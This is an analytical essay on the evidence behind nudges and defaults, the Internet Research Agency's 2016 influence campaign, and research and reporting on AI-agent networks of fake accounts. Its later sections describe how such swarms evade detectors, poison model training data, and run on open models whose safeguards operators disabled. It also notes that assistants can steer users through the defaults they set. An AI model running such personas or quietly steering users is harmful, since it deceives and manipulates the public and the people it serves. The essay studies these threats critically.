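*The effectiveness of nudging*, by Mertens and colleagues (2022), is a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of 447 effects from 212 publications. The average effect, measured in Cohen's d (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual outcomes), was 0.43, which Mertens and colleagues called small to medium. They found moderate publication bias but based their main conclusion on the uncorrected average. The meta-analysis began a dispute that includes another 2022 paper, *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*.

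Two groups of critics reanalysed the same data. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) combined two kinds of correction. One estimates how many statistically insignificant results are missing and gives more weight to those that were published. The other plots each study's effect against its precision and estimates the effect a perfectly precise study would find. The average effect fell to 0.04. *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions* (Szaszi, Higney and colleagues, 2022) applied three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08.

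Maier and colleagues found evidence neither for nor against an average effect of nudges as a whole, though their paper's title is easy to misread as evidence against one. The data fitted an average of zero and an average other than zero about equally well. The researchers did find evidence that nudges that give information have no average effect, and weaker evidence of the same for nudges that offer assistance, such as reminders. The evidence was inconclusive for nudges that change the structure of a choice, including defaults.

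Later work has mostly supported the critics. Stehlík (2025), in *Signal vs. Noise*, summarises a review of 14 meta-analyses covering more than 1,600 studies and about 30 million people. The review found a small positive average effect that was statistically indistinguishable from zero after correction. The reviewers rated most of the meta-analyses as low or critically low in quality and found no reliable way to tell which nudges would work.

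Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, reanalysed 144 estimates of attempts to make people save energy, recycle or drive less without paying them. After correcting for bias, they found strong statistical support for an average effect of zero. But almost all of that support came from one type of correction, which treats larger effects in smaller studies as a sign of bias. Small studies can also have larger effects because their organisers put more effort into each participant. The evidence was inconclusive when they used only the other type of correction, and also when they used both types on the 11 estimates classed in the data as nudges in a narrow sense.

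In September 2026, Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* objected that a near-zero average can hide real effects. In Mertens and colleagues' data, 91 per cent of the estimates were positive. The critics' models assume that true effects follow a symmetrical bell curve, so a centre near zero implies many harmful nudges in trials that nobody published. The data would fit equally well if most nudges did almost nothing, a few worked very well and hardly any backfired.

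This is a good objection to reading the average as "nudges never work". Replication Index's alternative figures are less persuasive. It calculates that the positive half of the critics' curves averages 0.44 in one model and 0.26 in the other. But the positive half of any bell curve centred on zero averages about 0.8 standard deviations, so these numbers mainly reflect how widely effects vary in each model. Data Colada had earlier argued that any average over such different studies is meaningless, whether corrected or not. One study in the pool found that cafeteria customers ate more when served larger portions, which has little to do with a text message about a vaccine.

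The nudge-unit trials largely avoid publication bias because the units reported all their results. They also show that an effect near zero can still change what many people do. Without a nudge, 17.2 per cent of people in those trials acted, which gives a standard deviation of about 38 percentage points. An effect of 1.4 percentage points is therefore a Cohen's d of 0.037, close to the 0.04 that Maier and colleagues found after correction. A psychologist running a laboratory study can reasonably treat an effect this small as zero, but for someone who contacts 10 million people, it means that 140,000 more people act.

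Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions*, conclude that researchers can't reliably predict whether a nudge will work, do nothing or backfire in a new setting. An operator with enough contacts could find out by testing. Detecting an effect of 1.4 percentage points takes about 12,000 people in each group, so an operator with a million contacts could try 50 versions of a message and keep the best. The first trial would overstate the best version's effect, because that version would be chosen partly by luck, but a second trial would correct for that.

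### Defaults

DellaVigna and Linos excluded trials that changed a default, which is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Changing a default tends to have larger effects than sending a message. The exclusion removed only one otherwise eligible trial from the 165 in the two units' records, because institutional constraints largely ruled out such changes.

In 2015, the German economists Felix Ebeling and Sebastian Lotz published a randomised trial with almost 42,000 households, in which an electricity supplier's website offered a green tariff that cost slightly more. About 7 per cent of the contracts sold were green when customers had to tick a box to get the tariff, compared with about 69 per cent when the box was already ticked. With a difference of 62 percentage points, a supplier would need fewer than 100,000 customers to move 60,000 of them to the green tariff. A message with an effect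 of 1.4 points would have to go to 4.3 million people to move as many.

Defaults can outperform reminders because they take effect when people do nothing. A reminder succeeds only if the recipient reads it, agrees and then acts, and some people drop out at each step. With a default, people who forget or are reluctant to fill in forms stay with the option the designer chose. Some people also take the default as a recommendation. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* (2023), interventions that changed the effort an option takes had an average effect size (d) of 0.52, against 0.20 for those that worked on memory. Neither figure is corrected for publication bias, so the ranking is more credible than the sizes.

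The evidence for defaults is more consistent than the evidence for other nudges, but defaults sometimes fail. Szaszi and colleagues' 2025 review cites a meta-analysis in which 17 per cent of default studies found no effect and 3.5 per cent found the opposite of the intended effect. In one of the failures, a clinic posted some patients an appointment for a colonoscopy and left others to book their own. Accepting the posted appointment took no effort, but patients still had to make the effort to attend, and attendance was 22 per cent lower in this group.

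A default can also increase sign-ups more than it improves the outcome they are meant to produce. Collins, in *How big is the effect of a nudge?*, asks whether organ-donation defaults should be called effective if they raise the number of registered donors but hardly change the number of donations. *Are behavioral economics interventions effective in increasing colorectal cancer screening uptake* cites similar evidence on pensions, where automatic enrolment had only a small effect on employees' savings after four years.

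An AI assistant sets defaults all day, though people don't usually call them that. When it proposes Thursday at ten for a meeting, puts one supplier at the top of a shortlist or fills in the privacy settings of a new account, the user can change the choice but often won't. Each suggestion needs only ordinary access, yet the assistant can set defaults routinely, which government nudge units could hardly ever do.

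Defaults are also a more direct way to change one specific decision. If a committee of nine is split five to four and one of the five can't come on Thursdays, meeting on a Thursday can produce a tie. Whether it does depends on whether anyone notices, and the absent member has a strong reason to object. If a million shortlists slightly favored one supplier, nobody would have a comparable reason to object, because each buyer would see only one list.

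### Repeating a nudge on the same person

An agent can also nudge the same person repeatedly. About eight days after the first text message, UCLA Health tested a second on 149,720 patients who still hadn't booked or had a vaccination, again sending nothing to a random holdout group. The second reminder raised vaccinations at UCLA Health by 0.8 points, compared with 2.8 for the first, and appointments by 1.1 points, compared with 4.4.

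The second message also had an effect, but less than a third as large as the first's. Patients may have tired of the messages, or the most willing may have already acted. Saccardo and colleagues favour the second explanation, which fits their other results. To tell these explanations apart, UCLA Health would have had to hold back the first text from some similar patients until the later date.

Repetition can work better when the behaviour has to continue. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers (2014) studied letters that the company Opower mailed repeatedly to American households, which compared each household's energy use with its neighbours'. Households cut their use after each of the early letters and then slipped back. The swings became smaller with later letters, and households were still responding after two years. If the letters stopped then, the savings shrank by 10 to 20 per cent a year, which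 is unusually slow. Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Beyond Bias*, note that when a behaviour takes sustained self-control, the effects of changing people's surroundings or information tend to weaken once the intervention ends.

Repeated messages can also drive people away. People may resist a message that seems to threaten their freedom to choose, which psychologists call "reactance", or they may simply be annoyed. Mette Trier Damgaard and Christina Gravert (2018) worked with a charity that sent its supporters reminders to donate. The reminders raised donations, but they also led substantially more people to unsubscribe from the mailing list. A trial that measured only donations would have missed that the charity had fewer people to contact next time. An operator who wants lasting control risks driving recipients away with every message, unless the next one appears to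 come from someone else.

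## Russian fake accounts and event invitations in the 2016 US election

Before and after the 2016 presidential election, employees of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a company in St Petersburg, routinely posed as Americans when writing to Americans. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* concluded that the Kremlin directed the IRA to harm Hillary Clinton's chances and support Donald Trump, but most of the agency's posts were about divisive subjects such as race, immigration and guns.

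The agency ran a coordinated account network, a set of accounts that pose as separate people but serve one operator. It paid staff, known as "trolls", to post inflammatory or misleading messages. According to Texas Monthly, the agency had trained more than a thousand people since 2013, and its office operated around the clock.

The accounts first had to find an audience. Each fake account spent months attracting real followers, whom the agency later used to spread divisive material, Senator Mark Warner said at a hearing recorded in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Social Media Influence in the 2016 US Elections* (2017). One Facebook page, Heart of Texas, mixed photographs of wildflowers with memes about secession and refugees. Texas Public Radio (2018) reported that people shared its posts 4.8 million times, more than any other IRA Facebook page's. On Twitter, the trolls used racial and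 political identities to get into separate groups of real users, according to *Russian Twitter disinformation campaigns reach across the American political spectrum*.

None of this required special access. Anyone with a Facebook account could start a page, post on it, announce an event or buy advertising for as little as 50 cents a day. The false identities broke Facebook's rules, but a reviewer who saw only a single post about wildflowers would have had no reason to remove it.

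The committee counted 10.4 million tweets, 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts. The agency spent about $100,000 on Facebook advertising over two years, while its running costs were about $1.25 million a month, though that figure may include its work in Russia and other countries. Staff time probably cost far more than the advertising, and networks run by AI agents could reduce that cost.

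Facebook estimated that about 29 million people received posts from the agency's pages directly over two years, and that about 126 million may have received one if sharing is included. Over roughly the same period, Americans received 33 trillion stories in their Facebook feeds. Facebook's estimates measure how many people the posts could have reached, not whether they changed what anyone thought or did, though Warner took such numbers as proof that the operation had succeeded.

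### Who received the tweets, and whether they changed their minds

To estimate the effect per contact, a researcher needs to know who received the posts and what those people thought before and after. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues, 2023) uses both kinds of data for 1,496 Americans. The polling company YouGov surveyed them in April 2016 and again just before the election, then asked afterwards how they had voted. The researchers collected 1.2 billion posts from the accounts these people followed and identified those from accounts Twitter had linked to the agency.

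One per cent of the respondents, about 15 people, accounted for 70 per cent of the exposures to the agency's posts, and ten per cent accounted for 98 per cent. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent's timeline contained about 4 of these posts a day, while the median respondent's contained none. The average timeline also contained 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians.

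Most of the agency's posts reached people's timelines because ordinary users had retweeted them. But the posts went mainly to people who already favoured Trump. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of them in their timelines as Democrats or independents did.

Eady and colleagues then compared each person's later answers with their earlier ones. The questions covered eight issues, such as the border wall, as well as ideology, the perceived distance between the candidates, and the choice between Clinton and Trump. They found no sign that people with more of the agency's posts in their timelines had moved further towards Trump or come to see the candidates as further apart. For the vote, they estimated a shift of 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.15 points away from him to 0.78 points towards him.

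The researchers compare this result with Trump's 0.77-point win in Wisconsin, which they call his closest state, although Michigan was closer, at about 0.2 points. The comparison also needs adjusting, because the interval describes Twitter users, who were about 21 per cent of American adults. If 0.78 per cent of them, the top of the range, switched to Trump and nobody else did, about 0.16 per cent of all voters would have switched. Each switch moves the margin by two votes, so the margin would move by about 0.33 points. This could have decided Michigan, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three. Even the largest effect in the range would probably not have changed the winner, unless the posts had a much larger effect in those states than elsewhere.

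In *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019) had earlier studied people who interacted with the agency's accounts, for example by following one or liking its tweets. They used two surveys, from October and November 2017, of 1,239 Republicans and Democrats who visited Twitter at least three times a week. About a fifth had interacted with one of the agency's accounts. For those who had, these interactions made up on average 0.1 per cent of their likes, mentions and retweets.

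The study measured six outcomes. Two were about feelings towards the other party, such as whether respondents would be unhappy if a relative married one of its members. Two were about political ideology, and two were about which political accounts people followed. Interacting with the trolls had no significant effect on any of them.

This is weak evidence, however, because only 44 people in the main analysis first interacted with the agency between the two surveys. A simple comparison of those 44 with the 1,106 who had not interacted can reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, which is over ten times the average effect of the American nudge units' messages. Bail and colleagues also tracked people's self-described ideology between February 2016 and April 2018, this time with 213 people who had interacted with trolls. They again found no effect, but could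 easily have missed one smaller than about 0.2 standard deviations.

People who mostly followed accounts from their own political side were the most likely to interact with the trolls, and people with a strong interest in politics were the next most likely. Bail and colleagues suggest that the trolls may have failed to polarise people because they mostly interacted with those who were already polarised.

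### What the two studies can't rule out

The most obvious gap in both studies is that they could miss small effects. For 17 of their 18 measures of attitudes, Eady and colleagues could rule out a relationship larger than 0.2 standard deviations, but that limit is still about five times the nudge units' average effect. They estimate that 32 million American Twitter users could have seen at least one of the agency's posts. If the posts had changed the minds of one in a thousand of those users, that would be 32,000 people, and neither study would have detected it.

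Neither study could assign the posts at random. Comparing people with their own earlier answers removes the influence of fixed differences between them, such as age or upbringing. But the results could still be biased if the people who received the most posts were already changing their views for other reasons. This could hide an effect or create a false one.

Both studies also covered only Twitter. The Senate committee found that the agency targeted African-Americans more than any other group, and that its Facebook page Blacktivist drew 11.2 million engagements. Bail and colleagues cite research suggesting that the agency tried to discourage African-Americans from voting. A Twitter survey in which about 15 people account for most of the exposure provides very little evidence about whether any such effort worked on Facebook or Instagram.

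The agency could also have influenced the election through journalists or politicians. If a newspaper or candidate repeats a false claim, it affects people who never saw the original post, so comparing exposed with unexposed users would miss that effect. Bail and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure whether candidates or the media changed their behavior. Eady and colleagues suggest that the operation's largest effect may have come from convincing Americans that it had succeeded, which gave them a reason to doubt the election result. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and much of that effect would come from the public reaction rather than the posts.

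### The 129 events

The agency also used Facebook to invite people to rallies and protests. Facebook told the Senate in written answers that the agency created 129 events between 2015 and 2017 (CNN, 2018). About 62,500 users said they would attend, and another 25,800 said they were interested. The Hill's *Six revelations from tech's answers on Russia's election meddling* reports that 338,300 accounts viewed the events, so about 18 per cent of the viewers said they would go.

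That rate isn't comparable to the much smaller 1.4-percentage-point effect of a typical government nudge. Saying "I will attend" takes one click and is even weaker evidence of action than the "I Voted" button. The viewers also weren't a random sample, since many had probably followed the page or responded to an advertisement. Facebook told the Senate that it had no data on whether the events took place. The Hill found that one New York rally organised by an IRA page drew between 5,000 and 10,000 people, but that doesn't show how many came because of the page.

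### Two crowds outside a Houston mosque

A small protest in Houston, which the agency ran entirely from St Petersburg, is much better documented. Heart of Texas, one of the agency's pages, advertised a rally to "Stop Islamification of Texas" outside the Islamic Da'wah Center at noon on 21 May 2016. Another of its pages, United Muslims of America, advertised a rally to "Save Islamic Knowledge" at the same time and place, as The Texas Tribune (2017) reported. Promoting both rallies cost about $200, according to MPR News' *How Russian-backed agitation online spilled into the real world in 2016* (2017).

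About a dozen people came to protest against the mosque, some waving Confederate flags, but nobody from Heart of Texas turned up. Houston Press put the number of counter-protesters at 60, while a local organiser told the television station KHOU that there were about 135.

The counter-protesters probably weren't answering a Russian invitation, at least not directly. *Researchers reverse-engineer 2016 Texas protest organized by Russian Internet Research Agency* (Hendrix, 2021) describes interviews that researchers at the University of Texas at Austin conducted with counter-protesters, local organisers and journalists. The interviewees said that existing activist networks had organised the counter-protest in response to the Heart of Texas page. They had recognised some of the people who said they would attend, including a member of a neo-Nazi organisation. The list of names on the event page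 therefore helped to bring people out, as friends' faces may have done in Facebook's voting reminder, although here the names were those of opponents.

There was no holdout group, and some of these people might have protested somewhere else that month. Still, the case for cause and effect is stronger than for the tweets. Heart of Texas chose the place and time. Without its invitation, it is hard to see why these two groups would have met outside that mosque at noon that day.

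### Why the invitations had a visible effect

The Houston invitation went to people who already disliked Islam and gave them an event to attend. Unlike a post meant to change someone's vote, it didn't have to overcome what they already believed. Government reminders also worked best on people who were already inclined to act.

The invitation could also succeed with very few responses. Richard Burr, the committee's chairman, said that about 12,000 people had viewed the anti-Islam event, according to Business Insider. A dozen protesters is one in a thousand of those viewers. A YouGov survey of 1,496 of them would be expected to include only one or two who went, too few to show a measurable effect. Moving one person in a thousand is usually not enough to change the result of an election, but a dozen people with flags outside a mosque are enough for a confrontation that local news will cover.

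Opposition to the protest increased its effect. In an election, messages for opposing sides tend to cancel out, but the agency wanted conflict, so it could gain from promoting both sides. For every person who protested against the mosque, between 6 and 11 counter-protested. If the protesters drew out all of the counter-protesters, k in the formula for the net effect is in that range. Such a high value depended on Houston's activists, who already knew one another and could organise quickly. Brad Limov, one of the Texas researchers, told Hendrix that the difference between the two crowds suggests it takes more than appeals on social media to get people to act.

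Local reporters helped too. Interviewees recalled that journalists covered the clash between the groups and seemed uninterested in who had called the protest. The Twitter studies couldn't measure this kind of effect on the media. However, nobody has shown that the coverage changed anyone's opinion of Islam or the election.

The $200 excludes most of the cost, because the agency's staff also had to build and keep Heart of Texas's audience, which eventually exceeded 250,000 followers. Once they had that audience, another invitation cost almost nothing, and the agency could keep issuing them as long as its accounts remained active. Its activity increased after the 2016 election, by 238 per cent on Instagram and 59 per cent on Facebook. In the autumn of 2017, the platforms suspended the accounts known to the committee, and the agency lost the audiences it had built on them.

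An operator can also attach itself to a protest that would happen anyway. In 2018, several activist groups in Washington were planning to oppose a rally by the white nationalist Jason Kessler and unknowingly worked with an IRA account on a Facebook event. Facebook removed the event, and Andrew Batcher, one of the organisers, objected that this made them look like "Russian pawns" when they had done the organising themselves. If Batcher was right, the agency added few or no people to the protest, and the removal mainly took publicity away from the real organisers.

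## Networks of fake accounts run by AI agents

The Internet Research Agency's largest cost was probably its staff, who wrote the posts and kept up the false identities. In January 2026, 22 researchers argued in *Science* that AI agents could take over this work and do parts of it better. Their paper, *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), calls a network of such agents a "malicious AI swarm". The agents keep the same identities and memories over time and work towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They adjust to the reactions they get, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms.

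Older botnets, which are networks of automated accounts, followed fixed scripts. They made a message more visible by repeating, liking and sharing it on a schedule, but they were poor at conversation. Schroeder and colleagues think recent advances remove several of these limits. One operator could run thousands of personas that respond to local events and only occasionally check in with a central controller. The agents could map who is connected to whom and tailor their messages to each community. By varying their photographs, slang and posting times, they could evade detectors that look for accounts that behave alike. They could also test many versions of a message, spread the best ones, and stay in a community for years.

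Most of these abilities increase how much a network can publish and how many people it can reach. Tailoring and testing could instead raise the effect of each contact, but testing depends on what the agents can observe. They see likes and replies within minutes but never see votes or private opinions, so a swarm would probably learn how to attract attention long before it learned how to change minds. Detecting an effect as large as the average government nudge also takes about 24,000 people per test. Schroeder and colleagues imagine agents running thousands of experiments an hour on voters, but even one thousand tests of that size would require 24 million people to see the messages every hour.

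In the agency's 2016 Twitter campaign, 1 per cent of users received 70 per cent of the exposures. Schroeder and colleagues use this to illustrate the limits of human labour, but the concentration depended on whom people followed and what their friends retweeted. A network that wrote a hundred times as many posts could still reach mostly the same 1 per cent, unless it also got into communities that the agency never entered.

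### How false consensus is meant to work

A swarm is meant to make it look as if many people already agree with a claim. Its agents join communities that have little contact with one another and introduce the same claim in each. They like and repeat one another's posts, so the claim looks popular and the platform's ranking system may show it to more people. Readers then see the claim coming from apparently unconnected people on both sides of a political divide. Schroeder and colleagues argue that people adjust their opinions more to what their peers seem to think than to evidence, and that those who are convinced will spread the claim themselves.

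Agreement is good evidence only when people reach it separately. If many people estimate something and their errors are unrelated, the errors mostly cancel out in the average. If the errors are correlated, the crowd is worth fewer independent people than it contains:

independent opinions = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of people and ρ is the correlation between their errors. A thousand people with a ρ of 0.1 give about as much information as ten independent people. If a thousand accounts all repeat one operator's view, ρ is 1 and they give only as much information as one person, but a reader who takes them for separate people counts that view a thousand times.

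It is less clear that seeing agreement changes what people do. In Facebook's 2010 voting experiment, the reminder without friends' faces still showed how many users had pressed "I Voted", and it had no measurable effect on turnout. The evidence of influence came from close friends, and a swarm's personas start out as strangers. This is a reason to doubt that a large crowd of strangers is enough to change behavior, although an agent that spends a year in a small community might become more than a stranger, and an opinion on an unfamiliar subject may be easier to change than turnout.

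Some of the harms in the *Science* paper don't require persuading a crowd. Thousands of personas could harass a journalist or politician until that person withdraws from public life, perhaps before the platform works out that the critics are fake. Like the Russian invitation to a protest in Houston, this can succeed even if almost everyone ignores it, because it only has to change one specific decision.

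A network can also publish text mainly to get it into the training data of language models. Schroeder and colleagues infer that this is the main aim of the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit. If a popular AI assistant repeated the articles' claims, the operator would reach the assistant's users without having to build an audience.

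A slow campaign against trust in courts and electoral commissions is the route that comes closest to lasting control, but it is also the most speculative. After such a campaign, the public might accept an "emergency" measure such as postponing an election. Schroeder and colleagues call all of these routes conditional and say several things could weaken them, including growing scepticism, a move to smaller online groups and renewed reliance on professional journalism. Platforms also have a financial reason to act if fake accounts drive users away. But some operators may be happy to get caught, because news of a fake network gives people a reason to distrust real accounts too.

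### Ten agents promoting a hashtag

Researchers at the University of Southern California and two other universities built a small imitation of X to test whether agents would coordinate without a person directing them (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025, *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*). It had 50 accounts, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag that only they knew at the start. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles drawn from real Twitter users in the 2020 US election. Half of these users were sympathetic to the operators' campaign and half were opposed.

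Each simulation ran for 50 rounds. In every round, an account received up to 100 recommended posts, half from accounts it followed and half from random others. It could then post, comment, re-share, follow someone or do nothing.

The researchers compared three conditions, running each three times. In the first, the operators knew only their goal. In the second, they also knew their teammates' names. In the third, they knew the names and held a planning session every five rounds, in which each operator proposed three ideas and a separate agent picked the five most common themes as the group's strategy.

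| | Goal only | Goal and names | Goal, names and planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Operators' comments that went to other operators | 48% | 63% | 65% |
| Overlap in what pairs of operators re-shared (0 to 1) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Original posts containing the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary accounts, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
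| Comments by ordinary accounts, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

On several measures, operators that knew their teammates' names coordinated nearly as much as those that planned together. One operator explained a re-share by noting that several teammates had already engaged with the post. Orlando and colleagues conclude that a network may not need a commander, because agents that can recognise their allies will start to support one another.

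The result is less striking than it sounds, because even operators who didn't know their teammates gave 82 per cent of their re-shares to one another. The secret hashtag probably identified them. The paper's main text also describes no explicit guidelines on coordinating, but an appendix describes the prompt with the teammates' names as adding "explicit instructions for coordination". If the appendix is right, the operators were partly doing what they were told, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the names from that of the instructions.

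The statistics also deserve some caution. Orlando and colleagues didn't test the differences in the first two rows for significance, because three runs per condition are too few. They did report highly significant differences for some other measures, such as the similarity of the operators' posts. But those tests counted every pair of posts as a separate observation, although all the posts in a condition came from the same three runs.

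The ordinary accounts re-shared operators' posts 59 per cent more often with planning than with neither names nor planning, but they didn't comment more, and the operators' audience became no more diverse. More than 80 per cent of the sympathetic accounts took up the hashtag after at most ten exposures, whereas opposed accounts needed substantially more. Reminders and the Russian tweets likewise mostly reached or moved people who already agreed. Orlando and colleagues note that using a hashtag doesn't mean endorsing the campaign.

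A university article by Ballon (2026), *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later ran 500 agents with consistent results. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that automated campaigns were "already technically possible". The study supports this for producing content, since the agents wrote, shared and adjusted without help, but it is much weaker evidence about how many people a campaign would reach. A fifth of the accounts were operators, and half of every feed came from random accounts, so nobody could easily avoid them. On a platform with 100 million real users, the same proportion would require 25 million fake accounts.

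### A simulated population of 10,000

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger simulation that also gives each ordinary user beliefs. Its simulated campaigns go through ten phases, from studying the audience through writing and spreading messages to evaluating the result. A "manager" agent privately guides the operators, but only the operators can post. The main experiments had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators. The researchers ran each experiment 13 times and paired every run with a baseline that had the same population but no operators.

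Each belief is a number from 0 to 10. When a civilian encounters a relevant post, a language model rates the post, and a fixed rule changes the belief:

change in belief = p × τ × u × r × λ × d × γ

In this rule, p is the model's rating of how persuasive the post is, γ is the model's confidence in that rating, τ is the civilian's trust in the post's source, and u is a weight for that civilian. The value of r shrinks when the civilian has seen the same post before, but never below a set minimum. λ is how fast this belief can change, and d is the direction in which the post pushes it.

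For example, if p is 0.5, τ is 0.4, λ is 0.1, γ is 0.8 and the other factors are 1, the civilian's belief moves by 0.016 points. The researchers measured a campaign's success as "lift", which is how much further the average belief moved towards the campaign's target than in the baseline run.

One campaign promoted both trust in Russia and support for eating insects. It raised the first by 0.130 points and the second by 0.132, each a little over 1 per cent of the scale. Another campaign, which attacked trust in public institutions, shifted beliefs by 0.336 points. About half of the civilians interacted with an operator in each campaign. The effects differed partly because 90 per cent of recorded exposures changed a belief in the campaign against institutions, compared with about 30 per cent in the other.

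All three results were statistically significant, but this shows only that adding operators reliably moves beliefs in the simulator. Under the rule, a post that the model rates as relevant, confident and persuasive always moves a trusting civilian in the post's direction. The size of the movement depends on λ, which the researchers choose. In the example, raising λ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the change from 0.016 to 0.032 points, without any change in how easily real people are persuaded.

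The rule also leaves out much of what makes people hard to persuade. It has no separate term for reacting against a message or hearing the opposite view from a friend. Gemma 4 31B both writes the posts and rates how persuasive they are. The simulation measures only beliefs on a scale, so it doesn't show whether a civilian whose trust in institutions falls by a third of a point would vote differently or refuse a vaccine.

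Olejnik and colleagues write that their results don't estimate real-world persuasion. Estimating it would require setting λ and the other weights from experiments on people, then checking the simulator's predictions against a campaign that wasn't used to calibrate it. Without this, the simulation is more useful for studying how a campaign moves through a network, since the researchers know which accounts are fake and can trace each change in belief to a particular post. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators only tested whether the software could handle the load and didn't contribute to the lift figures.

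### The campaigns of 2025 and 2026

AI agents were already running fake accounts on real platforms when Olejnik and colleagues published their simulation in August 2026. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, New York Times, 18 September 2026) described several such campaigns.

The groups behind these campaigns used open Chinese models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own computers, so no company can cut off their access. In most cases the operators had turned off the safeguards that would stop a model from creating fake accounts. Hundreds of agents then opened accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics and current events. US officials called it one of the first times that agents using Chinese models had handled every stage of an influence operation. The officials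 spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't easily check how much humans were involved. Investigators attributed the Chinese and Iranian campaigns to states and traced two others to private Israeli companies.

The Iranian accounts posed as ordinary Americans in major cities, posted memes and attacks on the Republican Party, and tagged journalists and politicians in their comments. A syndicated version of the article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), puts their following at nearly 80,000 people in the first half of the year. This is a generous measure of their reach, because some followers may have been fake and many real ones would have missed most of the posts. A single Russian page, Heart of Texas, had more than 250,000 followers.

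Neither number measures whether anyone changed their mind. If the posts had persuaded 0.4 per cent of the Iranian accounts' followers, the rate in the invented example of 10 million contacts, they would have persuaded about 320 people. Some US officials feared that similar campaigns would target voters before the midterm elections in November 2026. At the same rate, persuading 40,000 voters would have taken 125 times as many followers. Tagging journalists may have been a better strategy, since a single news story could reach far more people than the accounts could.

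The best-documented Israeli case involves IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. According to a US security official, its agents created thousands of accounts on four platforms and replied to posts about Israel's coming national elections. Some posts supported Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposed him.

IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, gave a different version of events, which The Jerusalem Post (2026) summarised. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts and handed them to agents, but only about 1,000 of them worked. The agents left comments to boost engagement and were not very successful. Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and described the project as defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

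If the agents created thousands of accounts themselves, they automated one of the slower parts of the work. If Sellek is right, they skipped that part by taking over accounts a person had bought, and nine in ten of the accounts were still useless. In either case, the purchase figure is a poor measure of the operation's real size.

A company accused of interfering in an election has an obvious reason to say that its accounts were a test and that they failed. The posts for and against Netanyahu could have been a test, but they could also have been an attempt to inflame both sides, as the Internet Research Agency had done. Sellek's admission that the agents did poorly is still more believable than the explanation of their purpose, because people who investigated the campaigns also called them "crude". Even if the purpose was defensive, real people were reading the comments ahead of an election.

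Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported on leaked internal documents suggesting that the Chinese company GoLaxy was using generative AI to build influence operations in Taiwan and Hong Kong. The case is known mainly through these documents. Such documents are good evidence of what a company intends or offers to do, but they don't establish how many people its posts reached.

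### What AI companies and platforms report

AI companies can read what the operators of these networks ask their models to write, and can sometimes find the resulting posts. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) described two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned.

One group appeared to belong to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company working for provincial governments. Its members asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, for short English comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts posing as Americans posted the results on X, next to links to genuine news stories. The group also asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. In work reports that they asked ChatGPT to polish, members described building believable everyday personas,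 making the accounts interact with one another, and keeping spare accounts in case Facebook removed some.

The other group asked for large batches of comments and for cartoons criticising American tariffs, in languages including Italian and Japanese. One user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a platform with comments. Fake accounts connected to this group also spread a false story that ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

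The output was varied and the planning fairly careful, but most posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI placed the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. Operations in that category stay on one platform and show no sign of spreading beyond the accounts that started them. OpenAI was a target and has a commercial interest in how the public sees data centres, so it had some reason to make the threat look serious. That makes its finding of almost no impact more credible.

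Meta has published less detail. In an August 2026 report quoted by The Jerusalem Post, it called the use of AI by such groups a "technically significant development" and wrote that automated systems could now produce, adapt and distribute content with little human involvement. Meta identified Iranian and Israeli campaigns that used AI. Its description covers output, but it could report far more about reach than an outsider could, because it can see which users saw a fake account's posts.

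Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including influence operations. DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (2026) recounts that Iranian state propagandists had Anthropic's model Claude write up the principles behind their influence operations, and also used it to organise the funeral of the Supreme Leader. A former editor-in-chief of the Russian outlet Sputnik Moldova used Claude to produce articles. These people used AI for office work, and a person decided what to do with the result. Anthropic also cautions that it chose its cases because they were notable and new, so readers can't infer from them what is typical.

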